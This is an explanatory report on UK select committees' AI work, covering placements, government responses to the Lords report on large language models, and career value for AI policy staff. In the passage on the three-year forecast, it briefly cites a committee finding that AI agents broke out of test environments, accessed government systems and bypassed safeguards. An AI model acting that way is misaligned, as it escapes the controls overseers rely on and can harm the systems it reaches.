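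The UKRI internship suits a wider range of AI students. It lasts three months, and applicants for the 2026 placements could ask to spend it with a select committee. Students must take it during their funded period, according to WRDTP's *UKRI Policy Internships Scheme*, so those near the end of a PhD need to check the dates early. The round for 2026 placements opened around June 2025 and closed in September. If UKRI keeps to that timetable, the next chance to apply will be in summer 2027.

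Thematic research leads are more senior. They work in Parliament three days a week, help its staff find and use research, and spend the rest of their time at their university. Professor Varuna De Silva of Loughborough University holds the AI and digital post in the 2024–26 group. The next group will serve from April 2027 to March 2029, so another general recruitment round before 2028 looks unlikely.

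The POST adviser job is the closest of these to a committee specialist's and had the same pay range in October 2025. The House of Commons' *Physical Sciences and Digital Adviser* (2025) required a science degree and a postgraduate qualification, or relevant work experience instead. Candidates also needed in-depth knowledge of at least one area of physical science or digital technology. The contract was for six months, with a chance of an extension or a permanent job.

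Of the placements in the table, only the sector transition fellowship is still open. It places 56 researchers in government departments and public bodies for 18 months, so they gain experience of policy work but don't join a committee's staff. Applicants need their head of department or dean to approve the time away and the budget, and it helps to ask well before February.

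## How much does the work change, and what is it worth for a career in AI policy?

Governments have accepted about two in five of the recommendations that Commons committees make, but a much smaller share of those for large changes. The Lords report on large language models has had similar results. Within a year the government had published senior figures' conflicts of interest, as the committee wanted. But it had not settled the copyright dispute by May 2026, and in December 2026 it was still refusing to make safety tests compulsory. Committee work trains staff well and gives academics access to Parliament, but there is little evidence that it leads to jobs in AI policy.

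### How often the government says yes

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell studied the recommendations of seven Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010. The government accepted 40% of them, according to Geddes (2018), in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*. It accepted 55% of those that asked for a small change, 31% of those that asked for a medium one and 14% of those that asked for a large one.

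Acceptance of a recommendation doesn't prove that the committee caused the change. Ministers can accept something their department already planned to do, and campaigners or regulators may have been asking for the same thing. A rejected recommendation can still influence policy if a later minister adopts the idea without crediting the committee. Officials may also improve a policy because they expect the committee to ask about it, and counting recommendations would miss this.

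It can even be hard to tell whether the government has accepted a recommendation. Donelan (2024), then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, answered the large language models report's 61 conclusions and recommendations in eight blocks, one of which covered fourteen of them. In much of the reply, she says that the government agrees and then describes work already under way, so two researchers could easily count the acceptances differently.

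### How staff and advisers affect what members see

For *Good Evidence* (2023), Geddes interviewed 26 MPs and 24 officials about how committees use evidence. Members had limited contact with written evidence, often through staff briefings, which gives staff a lot of influence over which points members notice. But committees usually preferred to base their reports on oral evidence, even where written submissions had identified the main issues. A specialist who finds an important point in a technical submission may therefore need a witness to make it in oral evidence.

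Only 26 of the 95 MPs he invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in evidence. Nearly all the officials he approached agreed to talk.

Geddes had earlier spent 14 weeks as a full-time research assistant to a Commons committee. In *The webs of belief around 'evidence' in legislatures* (2020), he argued that MPs and officials put political balance and breadth of evidence ahead of its quality. On a disputed question such as existential risk, staff will probably present both sides even if they think one has the better case.

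Advisers can have more influence than some members like. Kenny, Rose and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 157 people and followed two select committees closely for *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017). One peer called advisers "vital to any committee". An MP on the Commons communities committee said advisers were the main way research reached its members, but complained that one had shaped the research to support the adviser's own view. Another MP on that committee said that the adviser dealt mainly with the clerk, and that members were left to ask questions other people had written.

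Both complaints came from one committee, so they don't show how common the problem is. On the Lords committee in the study, the adviser was more available to members and helped them interpret the evidence. An adviser who works only through the chair and staff may be more likely to cause suspicion.

Committee staff told Kenny and colleagues that research had the most effect early in an inquiry, and that new research seldom changed much once the committee had received the written evidence.

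### Mandatory safety tests

Donelan accepted much of the Lords committee's case for compulsory safety tests but wouldn't commit to a date. She wrote that "some binding measures will ultimately be required" and that the government would not rush to legislate before it understood the risks. She promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but her party lost power in July.

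In the House of Lords debate that November, Lord Vallance, the Labour government's new science minister, promised a law that would put binding requirements on the few companies developing the most advanced models and give the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) a legal basis. But when peers asked about mandatory testing, the main thing the committee wanted in the law, he said the voluntary model was the correct one.

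Two years later, the law has not appeared. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the companies' safety assessments differ from the government's.

In October the government announced AI security plans that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). It also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This power would still be weaker than a duty on every developer to test before release.

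On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a duty. He said it could cause Britain to lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Liam Byrne says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds spoke less than three weeks after Byrne's committee published its report, and well before the government's formal response was due.

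Testing before release has gained support since 2024. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has called for it to become the norm. There is no sign that she got the idea from the Lords report, and ministers still oppose requiring such tests by law.

### Copyright

Besides a settlement of the copyright dispute, the committee wanted copyright holders to be able to check whether developers had used their work.

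Donelan reported that the voluntary talks had failed. She agreed that developers should be more open about their training data, but offered further discussions instead of options for a new law. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, wrote back the day the response came out and called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" (UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*). She also pressed the government again to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy (Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*).

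In November 2024 Vallance announced a formal consultation. Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which required the government to report on copyright and AI. Unlike the committee's recommendation, which ministers could put off, the Act was binding.

The committee tried again on 6 March 2026 with a second report, which favoured licensing and payment over broad exceptions to copyright. The report warned that AI was already affecting individual creators' work and income, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. The government's response of 15 May largely repeated what it had said a couple of months earlier, according to *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* by Slaughter and May, another law firm.

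Policy had clearly changed direction once before the 2024 report, when an earlier government dropped a plan to let developers use copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Stowell told the House of Lords that the government did so because content creators had reacted so badly. She did not claim that her committee had stopped the plan.

### Safeguards against regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the interests of the companies they should supervise. To guard against it, the committee wanted the science department and the AI Safety Institute to be more open about conflicts of interest.

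Donelan replied that the institute already required new members of its research unit to declare conflicts and that the department had a process for dealing with them, but she didn't promise to publish anything. In the November debate, Stowell told the House of Lords that the department had since published the conflicts of interest of key senior figures, which she called "a really good example to everyone else". She was also pleased that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions about its register of AI risks.

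Publishing conflicts is the committee's clearest success among these three requests. It was also the smallest request, since it needed no new law and cost little, which fits Benton and Russell's pattern. The committee plausibly had some influence, because it had asked in public and kept writing to the department after the response. But a new government had taken office in between and may have had its own reasons.

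By late 2026, individual conflicts of interest look like only part of the problem. According to a Guardian report cited by Constantin, officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator. The government needs the goodwill of the companies that make these models, so it may hesitate to regulate them even if every official has declared every shareholding.

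### The three-year forecast

The committee thought a catastrophe was unlikely by February 2027, and none on the scale it described has happened so far. That is only weak evidence that the committee judged the risk correctly, because three years without a catastrophe would have been the most likely outcome even if the true chance had been one in five.

The signs of danger have become much clearer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It also cited a warning from the head of MI5 that rogue actors were interested in using AI for biological weapons. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

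The Lords committee correctly said that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk, and called for immediate attention to the problem. Nearly three years later, the business committee put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first on its list of gaps.

The Lords committee's advice that existential risk must not distract policymakers has held up less well. Lord Knight, who joined the committee after the report, told the House of Lords in 2024 that AI could pose an extinction risk that needed a regulatory response. By late 2026 the prime minister was telling MPs that AI had reached a tipping point.

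### What staff gain and give up

Staff learn to turn a large amount of evidence into briefings a busy politician can use. One MP told Kenny and colleagues that these briefings were the most valuable research on the committee. Writing them is good preparation for most policy jobs, because ministers and chief executives are also short of time.

Specialists learn, from the outside, how government works. By comparing a response like Donelan's with the original recommendations, they learn how a department can agree with a proposal without committing to do anything. They also deal with companies, regulators, researchers and campaigners, and many of those contacts remain useful after an inquiry ends.

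An AI specialist may have skills that colleagues lack, since some officials told Geddes they had too little training in using quantitative data. But many staff described intense and constant time pressure, so a specialist is unlikely to have weeks to check a model evaluation.

The main costs are:

- **Impartiality.** Staff can't campaign for an AI law, even if their own committee has recommended one.
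- **Anonymity.** The report may list their names, but it won't show which paragraphs they wrote, so they have little published work to show a future employer.
- **Rotation.** A year on AI may end with a move to pensions or rail.
- **Few openings.** A Commons committee had only about six permanent staff when Geddes studied them, including people in operations.

Anonymity is probably the most serious of these for someone who wants to be known as an AI expert. A think tank researcher can build a reputation with two or three good papers, while a committee specialist depends more on references from people who saw the work.

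### What academics gain and give up

Advising a committee brings prestige and unusual access. Academics made up only 8% of witnesses in data from Geddes's earlier research, and a witness usually gets an hour or two with the members, while an adviser may work with them for months. Advisers also tend to be asked back. Kenny and colleagues found that many of the communities committee's advisers had worked on its previous inquiries, and that the committee invited past and present advisers to a private seminar.

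The work can also help an academic show that their research has had an effect outside the university. UK universities need such evidence because their funding depends partly on a national assessment of research that includes impact. But an appointment alone shows only that a committee valued someone's expertise, so the academic still has to connect their research to a change in policy or in the committee's conclusions.

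Demonstrating impact is harder for an adviser than for a witness. A witness can point to a quotation in the report, but an adviser's best contribution may have been a private warning that a draft was wrong. Public thanks from the chair, like Stowell's to Michael Wooldridge, are helpful but don't show what the adviser changed. An adviser who needs evidence of impact should ask the chair or clerk, at the end of the inquiry, for a letter describing their contribution as specifically as confidentiality allows.

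The fee is small for a senior academic, but the limits on other work may be a bigger drawback. A restriction like Wooldridge's, on policy work that overlaps with the inquiry, may be a minor inconvenience for a computer scientist who mostly publishes technical research, but it could prevent the head of an AI policy centre from speaking for months about the subject they are best known for.

### Where people go next

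The idea that committee work leads to AI policy jobs rests on anecdote. Daniel Schlappa, the clerk of the large language models inquiry, moved to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, in November 2024 after three years with the Lords committee. His new job was still in Parliament and wasn't specifically about AI. A clerk's move is also weak evidence of a junior analyst's prospects.

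Wooldridge isn't a good example either, since he already held senior posts when he became the adviser.

Some people have moved between parliamentary and university work or done both at once. By 2017 Chris Tyler, a former director of POST, was director of public policy in a department at University College London, and Caroline Kenny was working for both POST and that department. Neither case involved a select committee post or an AI job.

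Applicants can get better evidence by asking a committee's current staff where their predecessors went. They should ask about everyone who left in the past few years, because the people who got impressive jobs are the easiest to remember.

### How other AI policy jobs compare

Civil servants are closer to decisions than committee staff are, because they advise ministers in private before the government takes a position. A committee usually comments from outside. Civil service work on AI is also open to non-technical people. In 2024 the government's central AI risk team included lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as machine learning experts, according to Donelan. But civil servants have to support the current government's policy. An official who favours mandatory testing would now be working for ministers who have rejected it, while a committee specialist could help MPs question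 that decision.

The AI Security Institute is the better choice for someone who wants to work on the models themselves. By April 2024 it had hired 30 technical experts, and its technical team had a combined 168 years of frontier AI experience. That suggests an average of more than five years each, which would rule out many new graduates. Staff can also publish some of their work, and in November 2024 the institute released a detailed report on its pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute's findings can inform ministers and companies, but it is not a regulator.

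Think tanks offer the most freedom to advocate. Their researchers can publish under their own names and argue for a particular law, within the limits their employer and its funders set. They are further from ministers but may still be close to committees. Charities and other non-profit organisations supplied most of the evidence to the committees that Kenny and colleagues followed. Someone with a firm view on AI regulation may influence a report more clearly as a think tank witness than as an official drafting it.

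Pay is harder to compare because it depends on the grade, the employer and the technical skill required. A Commons specialist's starting salary of £43,614 is a useful baseline for comparing other advertisements. Technical experience is likely to make the biggest difference. In 2024 the government was already considering more flexible pay so that regulators could recruit specialists, which suggests that ordinary public sector salaries weren't attracting enough of them. Someone who could work as a machine learning engineer probably gives up more money by joining a committee than someone choosing between policy jobs.
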